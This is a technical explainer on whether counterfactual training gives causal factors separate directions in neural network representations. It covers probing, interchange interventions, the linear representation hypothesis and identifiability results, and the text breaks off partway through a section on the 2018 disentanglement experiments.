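# Does counterfactual training make causal factors separable in a neural network's representation?

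## Representations, causal factors and counterfactual training

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation of the input, and computes its output from that list. A causal factor is a property of the world, such as an object's colour or speed, that someone could change by intervening, with definite effects on other properties or on the data. Counterfactual training is any training whose data or loss (the measure of error that training reduces) carries information about what would have been different had one thing changed and everything else stayed the same. Some researchers expect such training to give each causal factor of the data its own part of the representation. This expectation draws on research into what networks encode internally and on the mathematics of cause and effect.

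### Vectors, directions and probes

Each layer of a neural network outputs a set of numbers called activations, one for each of its units, or "neurons". The activations of a layer with d units form a vector h, which is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector u of length 1. The dot product u·h (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add the results) gives the point's position along u. A subspace is the set of all points reachable from the origin by moving along a chosen set of directions. One direction gives a line, and two non-parallel directions give a plane.

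Directions matter because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts at once, whereas a direction can run across many neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the field of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. They set out the linear representation hypothesis, which in its strong form holds that

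h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is a fixed direction standing for one concept and each α is the strength of that concept in the current input. A weaker form applies this to some concepts only. Researchers have found many concepts that they can read off or alter along a single direction, but also concepts that networks spread over several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues therefore treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

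The standard tool for finding such directions is a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict some property z from the network's representations of many inputs for which z is known. Training the probe does not change the network. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so its weights pick out one direction. If the probe predicts z well on new inputs, z is decodable. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version as a way to compare layers, and reported that classes become easier to separate linearly in deeper layers.

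A good probe score shows that a behaviour can be decoded from a layer's activations, but the layer may play no part in producing that behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts when a language model will refuse a request. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the probed activations and the refusal. To rule that out, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the refusals change.

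### Structural causal models and Pearl's three levels

A structural causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. In the notation of Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, the rule for variable zᵢ is

zᵢ = fᵢ(εᵢ, parents of zᵢ)

The parents of zᵢ are the variables that act on it directly. The noise term εᵢ stands for everything else that affects zᵢ, and the model specifies a probability distribution over the noise values.

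A boat in a hidden current, an example that *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses, needs only two variables. Let X be 1 if the motor runs and 0 if it does not, and let Y be the distance in metres that the boat travels downstream in a minute:

X = ε₁
Y = 2X + ε₂

Here ε₁ is whatever determines whether the skipper starts the motor, and ε₂ is the unobserved push of the current, which averages 1 metre. The equations have a direction because starting the motor moves the boat, but towing the boat downstream does not start the motor.

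The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about such systems into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) named these levels the Pearl Causal Hierarchy. The notation below follows *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018).

| Level | Notation | Question about the boat |
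|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| x) | How far do boats travel when their motors happen to be running? |
| Intervention | P(y \| do(x)) | How far will a boat travel if someone starts its motor? |
| Counterfactual | P(yₓ \| x′, y′) | This boat drifted 3 metres with its motor off. How far would it have gone with the motor on? |

The association and intervention questions have the same answer on average, 3 metres, but only because skippers in this model ignore the current. If they started their motors mostly in strong currents, boats with running motors would average more than 3 metres, while the effect of starting a motor would stay the same. The counterfactual question has a different answer because it concerns one boat on one occasion. Pearl's rule is that answering a question at a given level requires information from that level or a higher one. Even a perfect experiment cannot provide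 information at the counterfactual level, because no one can observe how patients who received a drug would have fared without it.

With the equations in hand, one can answer the counterfactual question in three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the hidden circumstances from what happened. The motor was off and the boat went 3 metres, so ε₂ = 3.
2. Change one thing. Set X to 1 and leave everything else alone.
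3. Recompute. Y = 2 × 1 + 3 = 5 metres.

The average of 3 metres would have been the wrong answer for this boat, which was in an unusually strong current. Abduction gives an exact value here because the model has one unknown and a known equation. In most real cases it gives only a range of possible circumstances, some more probable than others. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) calls the requirement behind these steps a "same-world constraint". If we ask what would have happened if a robot had gripped an object from another side, the object's path may change, but its mass and friction must stay the same. Looking up other occasions when a robot used that grip does not meet the constraint, because those occasions may have differed in many other ways.

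A counterfactual pair is two examples that differ only in one factor and whatever changing that factor causes. The boat that drifted 3 metres and the imagined version of it that motored 5 metres in the same current are one such pair.

### Two factors in one representation

Most of what follows can be made concrete with a network that has to keep track of two factors, s and t, each either +1 or −1. Let s be an object's colour (red or blue) and t its direction of travel (right or left). Suppose the representation is

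h = s·u + t·v

where u and v are directions at right angles, so that u·v = 0. The four possible inputs then sit at the corners of a square. Reading a factor takes one dot product: u·h = s and v·h = t. Editing takes one subtraction: h − 2s·u flips the colour and leaves the direction of travel untouched.

Each factor can have its own direction even if no single neuron represents colour alone. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two neurons hold two variables along axes tilted by 20 degrees. With the same tilt here, u is about (0.94, −0.34) and v is about (0.34, 0.94), so each neuron's activation depends on both factors. An object with s = t = +1, for example, produces the activations (1.28, 0.60).

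A probe for colour can find the wrong direction even in this simple case. Suppose every red object in the probe's data moves right and every blue one moves left. Then s always equals t, every representation is s·(u + v), and a probe that points along v, the direction that encodes travel, will predict colour perfectly. This probe has found correlational structure, which is geometry that reflects which factors occur together in the data.

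An interchange intervention is a stronger test. Geiger and colleagues define it with two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the base input but sets a chosen part of its internal state to the value that part has when the network runs on the source input, then lets the network finish its computation. Suppose the network's task is to determine whether s and t have the same sign, the base is (+1, +1) and the source is (−1, −1). Swapping only the component along u changes the base state from u + v to −u + v, the state for a blue object moving right. If the network uses u for colour, its output should now be "different". Both original runs gave "same", so the new output cannot have come from either input alone. Swapping the whole state would reproduce the source's output, "same".

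The result depends on which part of the state is swapped. In the tilted version, swapping the first neuron instead of the component along u gives the state (−1.28, 0.60). This state lies at −1.41 along u and 0.12 along v, which matches none of the four inputs. Geiger and colleagues therefore also define a distributed interchange intervention, which converts the state into new coordinates, makes the swap there and converts the result back.

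The same test works without geometry. The Stanford AI Lab blog describes a network that adds three numbers, and the hypothesis that one hidden unit stores the sum of the first two. The network outputs 9 on the input (1, 3, 5) and 15 on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, copying that unit's value from the second run into the first should change the first run's output to (4 + 5) + 5 = 14.

### Three kinds of counterfactual training

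Researchers have brought counterfactuals into training in at least three ways, which put quite different demands on a network.

One approach is to train on edited or paired examples. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) simulated two circular objects that move and collide in a flat arena, and trained a network with a 192-dimensional hidden state to predict their motion. Some of the training trajectories were factual. Others were counterfactual and matched a factual trajectory up to a chosen moment, when Liu and Chen changed one velocity component of one object, leaving both positions and all other velocity components unchanged. The simulation then continued, so the edit could change later positions and collisions. The counterfactuals appear only in the training data, and no term in the loss specifies how the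 network should store velocity.

A network can also learn from differences between the outcomes of alternative actions. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, start from one state of a simulated body, copy the simulation once for each candidate first action, and run every copy with the same random disturbances and later actions. They then subtract the average outcome from each outcome and train the network to predict the result. In the boat example, the two outcomes are ε₂ and 2 + ε₂ metres and their average is 1 + ε₂, so the training targets are −1 and +1 whatever the current. Removing the effects that all the actions share is efficient for choosing between them, but this loss does not reward representing the current, so that factor may be missing from the representation.

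*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) keeps the ordinary prediction loss and adds a contrastive term that separates the futures of different interventions. An optional further term trains the network to predict the outcome of each intervention, to guard against what the paper calls "arbitrary representation spread". This concern is reasonable, because a loss that rewards distance between internal states can produce meaningless distance.

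The remaining method, interchange intervention training, which the Stanford AI Lab blog also describes, trains the network on swapped internal states. The adding network must output 9 for 1, 3, 5, and must also output 14 when 4 + 5 has replaced 1 + 3 at the chosen unit. The counterfactual is a change to the network's own state, and the researcher decides beforehand which part of the network should hold which variable. If a factor later turns up in that part, the training method put it there. Training on edited examples or alternative actions doesn't specify where a factor should go, so it would be more surprising if a factor ended up with its own direction.

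*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a different method, which trains classifiers so that their counterfactual explanations are plausible and actionable. Such an explanation tells a rejected loan applicant, for example, what would have to change for the classifier to approve the loan. It would not be actionable if it required the applicant to become younger.

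### The claim and its appeal

The claim is that counterfactual training gives each causal factor its own direction or subspace in a network's representation, so that changing one factor in the world changes only that factor's part of the representation. The survey *World Models* (2026) presents a similar goal for world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. Under that goal, the geometry of the network's internal state should reflect how the environment's dynamics really divide into factors.

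A simple argument for counterfactual training is that it repeatedly isolates the effect of one factor, which ordinary data seldom do. In the running example, when two inputs differ only in s, the contribution of t cancels and their representations differ by exactly 2u. Training can present many such pairs or require the network to predict the difference between them.

However, a network can predict accurately without this geometry. Let w be a third direction at right angles to u and v, and suppose a network stores colour along u when the object moves right and along w when it moves left. The network keeps all the information about both factors, and a linear probe along u + w reads colour without error. But an interchange intervention on u changes the colour of objects moving right and has no effect on objects moving left. This network could also reach perfect accuracy when trained on counterfactual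 pairs. Without further assumptions, we therefore need experiments to find out whether training in practice tends towards a constant direction for colour or towards a representation like this one.

Separability matters to interpretability researchers because they could read and edit separable factors one at a time. For example, they could read the speed a network has encoded for an object, or alter that speed and watch the prediction change, while leaving the colour as it was. Barez and colleagues note that linear features make analysis tractable because simple methods are enough to find, measure and manipulate them. Joshi and colleagues, however, point to cases in which a linear probe scores well but pushing the activations along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour. Liu and Chen similarly note that a probe may decode a physical quantity that the network's dynamics do not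 use.

If counterfactual training made causal factors separable, researchers could use it to build networks that are easier to inspect, instead of trying to untangle their representations after training. Finding separate directions for these factors in a counterfactually trained network would not be enough to show that the training produced them, because the same directions might appear in a network trained only on factual data, or the separation might come from the method used to find them.

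## What it means for causal factors to be separable

Researchers use "separable" for at least five properties of a representation. The table defines each one for the running example, where h(s, t) is the representation of an object with colour s and direction of travel t. A counterfactual pair for colour consists of h(+1, t) and h(−1, t).

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Decodability | Some weights p and threshold c give p·h(s, t) > c exactly when s = +1 |
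| Constant direction | h(+1, t) − h(−1, t) = α(t)·u for every t, with α(t) > 0 |
| Additive composition | h(s′, t′) − h(s, t) = [h(s′, t) − h(s, t)] + [h(s, t′) − h(s, t)] |
| Orthogonality | u·v = 0, where u and v are the constant directions of the two factors |
| Separate coordinates | h(s, t) = (a(s), b(t)), so that each neuron depends on one factor |

### From decodability to separate coordinates

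A representation with one of the properties in the table usually has the ones above it, but it may lack the next one down. For example, colour is decodable in the network that stores it along u for objects moving right and along w for objects moving left. But colour has no constant direction in that network, because the network's pairs differ by 2u when the object moves right and by 2w when it moves left.

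Changing a factor can always shift the representation in the same direction while the size of the shift depends on another factor. Suppose h = (2 + t)s·u + t·v, where s is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and t is 1 for an object moving right and −1 for one moving left. Changing blue to red adds 6u if the object is moving right but only 2u if it is moving left. These shifts are parallel, but the separate effects of changing colour and direction of travel don't sum to the effect of changing both. For a blue object moving left, changing the colour adds 2u and changing the direction of travel adds −2u + 2v, for a total of 2v, whereas changing both at once adds 4u + 2v.

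In that example only colour has a constant direction. If both factors had one, and the two directions were not parallel, the four states would form a parallelogram. Its opposite sides are equal, so additive composition would follow.

The order can fail when factors share a direction. With h = (s + 2t)·u, each factor has a constant direction and changes add exactly. But the four states lie on a line at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and their colours alternate between blue and red, so no threshold separates the colours. Something similar can happen in any network that stores more factors than it has dimensions, because the factors' directions cannot all be linearly independent.

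Additive composition also allows directions that are not orthogonal. In h = s·u + t·(u + v)/√2, the directions for the two factors are 45 degrees apart. The dot product with u gives s + 0.71t, so the reading for colour depends partly on travel. The dot product with u − v gives exactly s, but editing the colour still means adding or subtracting 2u. The direction for reading a factor and the direction for editing it are the same only if the factors are orthogonal.

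Finally, the representation with axes tilted by 20 degrees has orthogonal factors but no separate coordinates, since both neurons respond to both factors.

Which forms of separability matter depends on which changes of coordinates one regards as harmless. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. An invertible linear map, which may stretch and shear the space, preserves decodability, constant directions and additive composition, but may not preserve right angles. A rotation preserves right angles too, but can still mix factors that were in separate coordinates. A claim that factors are orthogonal therefore needs a reason for measuring angles in one coordinate system rather than in a sheared version of it.

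### Abstract and disentangled representations

Two terms from neuroscience and machine learning cover parts of this list. In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025) call a representation abstract if it encodes each factor linearly and different factors in approximately orthogonal directions. They call it disentangled if it encodes the factors orthogonally, linearly or not. If a network stores an object's compass heading on a circle in one plane and its colour along a line orthogonal to that plane, the representation is disentangled but not abstract, because no weighted sum of the activations gives the heading in degrees.

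Neither definition requires each factor to have its own coordinate. Vafidis and colleagues argue that encoding one factor per neuron is not special, because a linear readout can isolate orthogonal factors in any orientation. They want both fields to adopt this broader sense of "disentangled".

The paper uses "abstract" and "disentangled" inconsistently. In its main theorem, which concerns networks that perform many classification tasks at once, a representation is abstract if its factors are linearly decodable, and disentangled if they are also orthogonal. A representation with factors 45 degrees apart could be abstract in the theorem's sense without meeting the definition.

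The test for abstraction used by Vafidis and colleagues is more useful than either term. They train a linear readout on three quadrants of a space with two factors and test it on the fourth. Ordinary probing can miss a direction that changes with context because it draws training and test inputs from the same mixture. In the network that uses u and w, a colour readout trained only on objects moving right would give the same answer for every object moving left. In their example, a readout trained to recognise ripe bananas should also work on mangos if ripeness has a constant direction.

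### The number three in 46 vision models

Real image encoders often fail this kind of transfer. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish three notions of linearity. A factor is linearly separable if a linear classifier can decode it. It is directionally linear if each particular change of value, such as from two to three, always shifts the representation in the same direction, though the size of the shift may vary. Additive linearity also requires the size to stay the same. This is equivalent to additive composition, since changing colour adds the same vector for every direction of travel exactly when the effect of changing both factors is the sum of their separate effects.

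Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 encoders for directional linearity on ten changes, including two to three, dog to horse, and clean to dirty. They divided the images for each change into visually distinct groups, or regimes. The regimes for changes in number were handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres, and dots.

Photographs rarely come in exact counterfactual pairs. A handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width. So within each regime, the researchers paired images of 2s with images of 3s to minimize the total distance between their embeddings. They averaged the embedding differences over all pairs but one, measured the cosine between this average and the left-out pair's difference, and repeated this for every pair. They then checked whether the direction from one regime matched the differences in another. The baseline used randomly chosen pairs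 of images.

Within a regime, the cosines beat the baseline in 99.1% of 2,530 tests. Across regimes, they did so in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests, and the rate varied widely:

| Change | Cross-regime tests above baseline |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 94.6% |
| Ripe to unripe | 68.5% |
| Two to three | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

Sonthalia and colleagues use the term fragmented linearity for having local directions but no global ones, as in the u-and-w network. They found this pattern in practice. One encoder trained on labelled images had a direction for two to three within each regime, but in 8 of the 12 cross-regime comparisons the directions matched no better than chance. For CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, all 12 matched better than chance. Encoders with stronger directions within regimes also tended to have directions that agreed more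 across regimes.

The 99.1% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two groups with clearly different means will usually pass. The average difference equals the mean embedding of the threes minus that of the twos, no matter how the images are matched. The labelled-image encoder scored 0.45 on handwritten digits, an angle of 63 degrees, so the differences are detectably aligned but far from parallel. The cross-regime tests are more informative, because a difference in means within one set of images gives no reason to expect the same direction in another. Success on these tests may still have a visual explanation. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that age and object identity transfer well because wrinkles and shapes look similar in every regime, whereas three fingers and the digit 3 share no such cue.

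### Dependent factors can still be separable

One could try to avoid counterfactual pairs altogether and require the parts of a representation to be statistically independent across the data. This is the wrong test for causal factors, because causes and their effects are usually dependent. Altitude and air temperature are an example. Suppose that, in some region,

T = 15 − 6.5A + ε

where A is altitude in kilometres, T is temperature in degrees Celsius and ε is the effect of the weather, which does not depend on altitude. High places are cold, so A and T are strongly dependent in the data. Someone can nevertheless heat the air at a fixed altitude, which leaves the altitude as it was, or send a balloon up, which changes both.

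A representation that stored A and T in separate parts would fail a test of independence, while one that stored A and ε separately would pass. But ε is how warm the air is for its altitude, so recovering the temperature would require combining the two parts. Independence can also hide a causal link. If a perfect thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees in all weather, indoor and outdoor temperature are unrelated in the data, even though cold weather cools the room.

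Causal links between factors also affect the directions that counterfactual pairs give. Suppose a network represents altitude A, in kilometres, and temperature T, in degrees, as h = A·u + T·v, where u and v are orthogonal. If a balloon rises by one kilometre in the same weather, the air around it cools by 6.5 degrees, so h changes by u − 6.5v. Heating the air by one degree changes h by v. These two changes are far from orthogonal, even though u and v are orthogonal. To isolate u, researchers would have to raise the balloon and heat the air around it by 6.5 degrees. A reported "direction for altitude" is therefore ambiguous unless the researchers state whether they held temperature fixed.

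*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines separability by which combinations of values are possible, regardless of how often they occur. In the paper, a concept is a factor that one can change in isolation. Let W and Z be two concepts with two values each, and let Y(w, z) be the word a language model would output if W had the value w and Z the value z. W and Z are causally separable if Y(w, z) is well defined for every combination of w and z. English-to-French and male-to-female are causally separable, with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" as the four outputs. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot be changed from English to both French and Russian at once. By the same standard, altitude and temperature are separable, since someone could in principle set them to any combination.

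Park and colleagues define a concept's direction using counterfactual pairs of words. If γ(y) is the vector a model assigns to the output word y, the differences γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") should both be positive multiples of the same vector, γ_W. This definition has an advantage over probing. If French text were mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to respond to maleness as well. The difference between "king" and "roi" avoids this problem because both words are male.

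A single pair of words can illustrate more than one concept, however. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that "king" and "queen" also differ in their first letter and are neighbouring playing cards. Averaging over many pairs helps, because "man" and "woman" do not differ in the same ways. They also object that no pair of single words represents a concept such as truthfulness.

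### The causal inner product

Angles between these directions raise a difficulty of their own. The models in question predict the next word by

P(y given x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

where λ(x) is the vector for the preceding text x. Take any invertible matrix M, replace every γ(y) by Mγ(y), and multiply every λ(x) by the transpose of M⁻¹. All the dot products λ·γ stay the same, and so do all the predictions. But if M is the shear that leaves (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), two directions at right angles end up 45 degrees apart. Training depends on the vectors only through the predictions, so it does not determine the angles.

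Park and colleagues respond by choosing a new way to measure angles. A causal inner product is one under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are orthogonal. To find a formula for it, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its values on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Let λ_W and λ_Z be the vectors that read the two concepts from a word's vector. The assumption then becomes

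λ_Wᵀ Cov(γ) λ_Z = 0

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. A causal inner product also links each concept's reading vector to its word direction. With one convenient choice of scale, λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, and substituting this for both concepts gives

γ_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_Z = 0

The left-hand side is the inner product that Park and colleagues use. Computing it is equivalent to whitening the word vectors, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction, and then measuring ordinary angles.

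The definition of causal separability concerns possible changes, but the formula holds only if separable concepts are also uncorrelated over the vocabulary. Park and colleagues stress that this is a weaker assumption than independence in running text, where separable concepts may well be correlated. Their results include an apparent exception. Capitalisation and language are separable, since one can capitalise a word in any language, yet the direction for capitalisation was not orthogonal to most of the language directions. They suggest that differing conventions, such as the German practice of capitalising all nouns, may be the reason. If so, the correlation between capitalisation and language affects the geometry despite the correction.

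They tested the approach on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of them, the difference between two counterfactual words lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than the difference between two random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product. When they added the male-to-female vector to the representation of "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen".

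That intervention is weaker evidence than it might seem, because at the last layer it tests the same quantity as the measurement. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")), so adding a multiple of λ_W to λ must shift them by that multiple of the inner product between γ_W and the word difference. That inner product is what measured the alignment of the pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory covers only this last layer and cannot justify claims about earlier ones.

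### Random vectors are nearly orthogonal too

Two directions in a high-dimensional space can be nearly orthogonal by chance, so their near-orthogonality need not have a causal explanation. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. For Gemma-2B, a language model whose representations have 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.02.

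*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* presses this objection against Park and colleagues' inner product and against its extension to hierarchies. In that extension, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed that a specific concept consists of the general one plus an orthogonal refinement:

(mammal − animal)·animal = 0

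Here each word stands for the concept's vector after whitening. They tested such relations on 957 concepts in Gemma. *Intricacies* repeated parts of the analysis with the original code and found similar near-orthogonality for emotion words, although one would expect joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. It also found near-orthogonality for categories of unrelated objects, and even for random word vectors from an untrained model.

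Whitening makes matters worse, because it pushes word vectors apart. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all its word vectors exactly orthogonal. *Intricacies* then invents a hierarchy: the letters a, b and c are "bleggs", and a is a special kind of blegg called a "lant". Let a category's vector be the average of its members' vectors, each of length 1. Then

blegg·(lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

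and the made-up hierarchy passes. (*Intricacies* adds the members' vectors instead of averaging them, in which case this particular relation fails, but the objection stands with averages.) Real models have far more words than dimensions, so their relations hold only approximately, with errors of the order of 1/√n.

Kiho Park replied that the original experiments had indeed lacked sufficient baselines, and added some. If each concept's true parent is replaced by a random one, r, the cosine between child − r and r is no longer zero. He concluded that high dimensionality alone could not explain the result. Lee and colleagues are not persuaded. If the child is nearly orthogonal to r, then

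(child − r)·r ≈ −r·r

and this cannot be zero unless r is. For vectors of equal length the cosine should be about −0.71.

The bleggs show why the baseline provides little evidence. A lant passes the test with its own parent and fails it with a random one, even though the hierarchy is meaningless. The baseline detects that a category's vector contains part of each member's vector, which averaging guarantees. A fair control has to keep the nesting of the categories but scramble the words in them. The nonsense categories in *Intricacies* do this, as does another of Park's baselines, which shuffles the word vectors.

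In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) later tested mathematical concepts such as group and ring in language models. This test removes most of the overlap in construction because it builds each vector from a separate set of texts. Using Park, Choe and colleagues' method to estimate the vectors, Gangloff found that the predicted orthogonality did not hold. The comparison is not exact, because the original test used categories of words, whereas Gangloff defines each concept by texts about it.

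Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) take a more promising approach in *When Language Representations Interact*. They accept that whitening can produce near-orthogonality and examine which pairs depart from it. Across 28 contrasts between eight European languages, in three models, the departures followed known linguistic relationships. Chance would not produce that pattern, but shared vocabulary and spelling might, so it is evidence of real structure but not of causal structure. The objection also does not apply to the parallel differences in Park and colleagues' experiments, because the differences between random pairs of words, used as a baseline, were not parallel.

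### Cycles, hierarchies and factors tied together

The definitions can give different results when a factor has more than two values. Days of the week form a cycle, and Lee and colleagues list studies that found circular representations of them in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. If day k sits at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), a linear classifier can separate any one day from the other six. But the step from each day to the next cannot have a constant direction, because seven steps in the same direction from Monday would not return to Monday.

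Sonthalia and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it assigns a direction to each change of value. Monday to Tuesday may have one direction and Tuesday to Wednesday another, as long as neither depends on, say, the language of the text. The seven days can then lie in their own plane and still combine additively with other factors. So a cyclic factor can be separable from the other factors without having a single direction, and editing it means moving along a curve.

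Mammal and animal are a harder case. They are not causally separable, since nothing can be a mammal without being an animal. One can still change bird to fish while leaving "animal" alone, which is why Park, Choe and colleagues require the refinement to be orthogonal to the general concept. But approximately this geometry can also come from correlations. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in a tree of categories tend to appear near one another in text. They measure this for words i and j by approximately

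M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i·P_j))

where P_ij is how often the two words occur together and P_i and P_j are how often each occurs. They assume that M_ij depends only on the distance between the words in the tree and falls as the distance grows.

Word2vec, a method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, builds them from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix M. In a symmetrical tree, swapping the two branches below any node leaves M unchanged, so the eigenvectors can be chosen so that each either depends only on a word's depth in the tree or takes opposite signs on the two sides of a split. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading eigenvectors for larger branches have larger eigenvalues. The main directions therefore separate plants from animals, and later directions separate birds from fish. Nava and Wyart found this pattern in the word vectors of both word2vec and Gemma 2B. A hierarchy in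 the geometry is therefore poor evidence that a model treats "animal" as a separate factor.

Co-occurrence is symmetrical, but inclusion is not, since every mammal is an animal but not every animal is a mammal. Gangloff found that vectors for mathematical concepts reflected how close two concepts were in the hierarchy, but not which included the other. Simple word statistics captured this closeness at least as well, and the vectors no longer reflected it once he removed what those statistics explained. A probe on the models' activations could detect whether an object was an instance of a given structure, so the models did hold some of the missing information, and the limitation lay in how the vectors were constructed.

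Some factors cannot vary separately. Suppose a network stores the number of red objects, r, and the number of blue objects, b, as r·u + b·v. A probe can decode the total perfectly along u + v. But no counterfactual pair changes the total while keeping both counts fixed, so every direction trivially satisfies a requirement about all such pairs. A high probe score for the total is therefore not evidence of a third factor.

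The same caution applies to mutually exclusive values. If the vectors for English, French and German are orthogonal and equally long, the English-to-French and English-to-German contrasts have a cosine of ½, because both subtract the English vector. Marinov and colleagues accordingly report near-orthogonality mainly for contrasts with no language in common. If each of their eight languages had one fixed vector, all 28 contrasts would fit in seven dimensions, and it would be more accurate to describe language as one factor with eight values than as 28 separable factors.

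## Why factual data do not determine the factors

Most networks learn from factual data, in which each example appears once, as it occurred. A generative model describes how the factors produce such data. It consists of a probability distribution over the factors z = (z₁, z₂, …) and a function g that turns the factors into an observation x = g(z), such as an image. A network trained on separate factual observations can at best learn the distribution of x.

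The factors are identifiable if the distribution of x and the stated assumptions leave only harmless ambiguities. Under the definition in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026), two models that satisfy the assumptions and give the same distribution of x may differ only in the order of the factors and the scale of each one. One model may list speed before size, or use the logarithm of speed, but it may not replace speed and size with two mixtures of them. The definition takes the distribution of x as fully known, so more data of the same kind cannot help where identifiability fails.

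### Two Gaussian factors rotated by 45 degrees

Take images of discs that differ in size, z₁, and brightness, z₂. Both are in standard deviations from the average, and they are independent and Gaussian. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π)·exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the plane leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

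w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2
w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The rotated factors w₁ and w₂ are also independent and Gaussian. A second generative model can therefore draw w₁ and w₂ at random, rotate them back and apply the same g. It produces every image with exactly the same probability as the original model, so no number of images can distinguish the two. But its factors are "large and dim" and "large and bright". A disc of average brightness that is one standard deviation larger than average has factor values (1, 0) in the original model and (0.71, 0.71) in the second. Changing only the size therefore changes both of the second model's factors.

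Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis and called it factor rotation, as *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) recounts. When g is linear, a method called independent component analysis solves it if the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian. For example, two independent uniform factors fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, and at the tip where w₁ is largest, w₂ must be zero. The rotated variables are therefore dependent, so requiring independence picks out the original axes.

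### The impossibility theorem

The solution fails when g can be any nonlinear function. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet every component of f(z) depends on every factor. Their construction reduces the general case to the rotation:

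1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate.
4. Undo the second step, then the first.

Suppose two factors are already uniform and have the values (0.9, 0.5). Converting them to Gaussian values gives (1.28, 0), the rotation gives (0.91, 0.91), and converting back gives (0.82, 0.82). The same steps leave (0.5, 0.5) unchanged. Raising the first factor from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore moves both new variables by 0.32.

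The shift in the new variables also depends on the second factor. If the second factor is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same change in the first factor moves the new variables from (0.18, 0.82) to (0.50, 0.97), a shift of 0.32 and 0.15. A network that stored these variables would have no constant direction for the first factor. A plain rotation would keep a constant direction for each factor and the right angle between them, but the factors would no longer have separate coordinates.

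A training method that uses only x cannot distinguish z from f(z), and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other. A later summary of the work, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), stresses that this holds even with infinite data, but that the theorem does not account for any special structure in real generative processes. Training might favour the true factors because of such structure, or because of biases built into the network. The theorem shows only that any bias towards them must come from something other than the distribution of x.

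### The 2018 experiments and what followed

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods. All six were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a few noisy numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Most of the variants add a penalty that pushes these numbers towards statistical independence. The team used six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each method, and scored the models with six measures of disentanglement.

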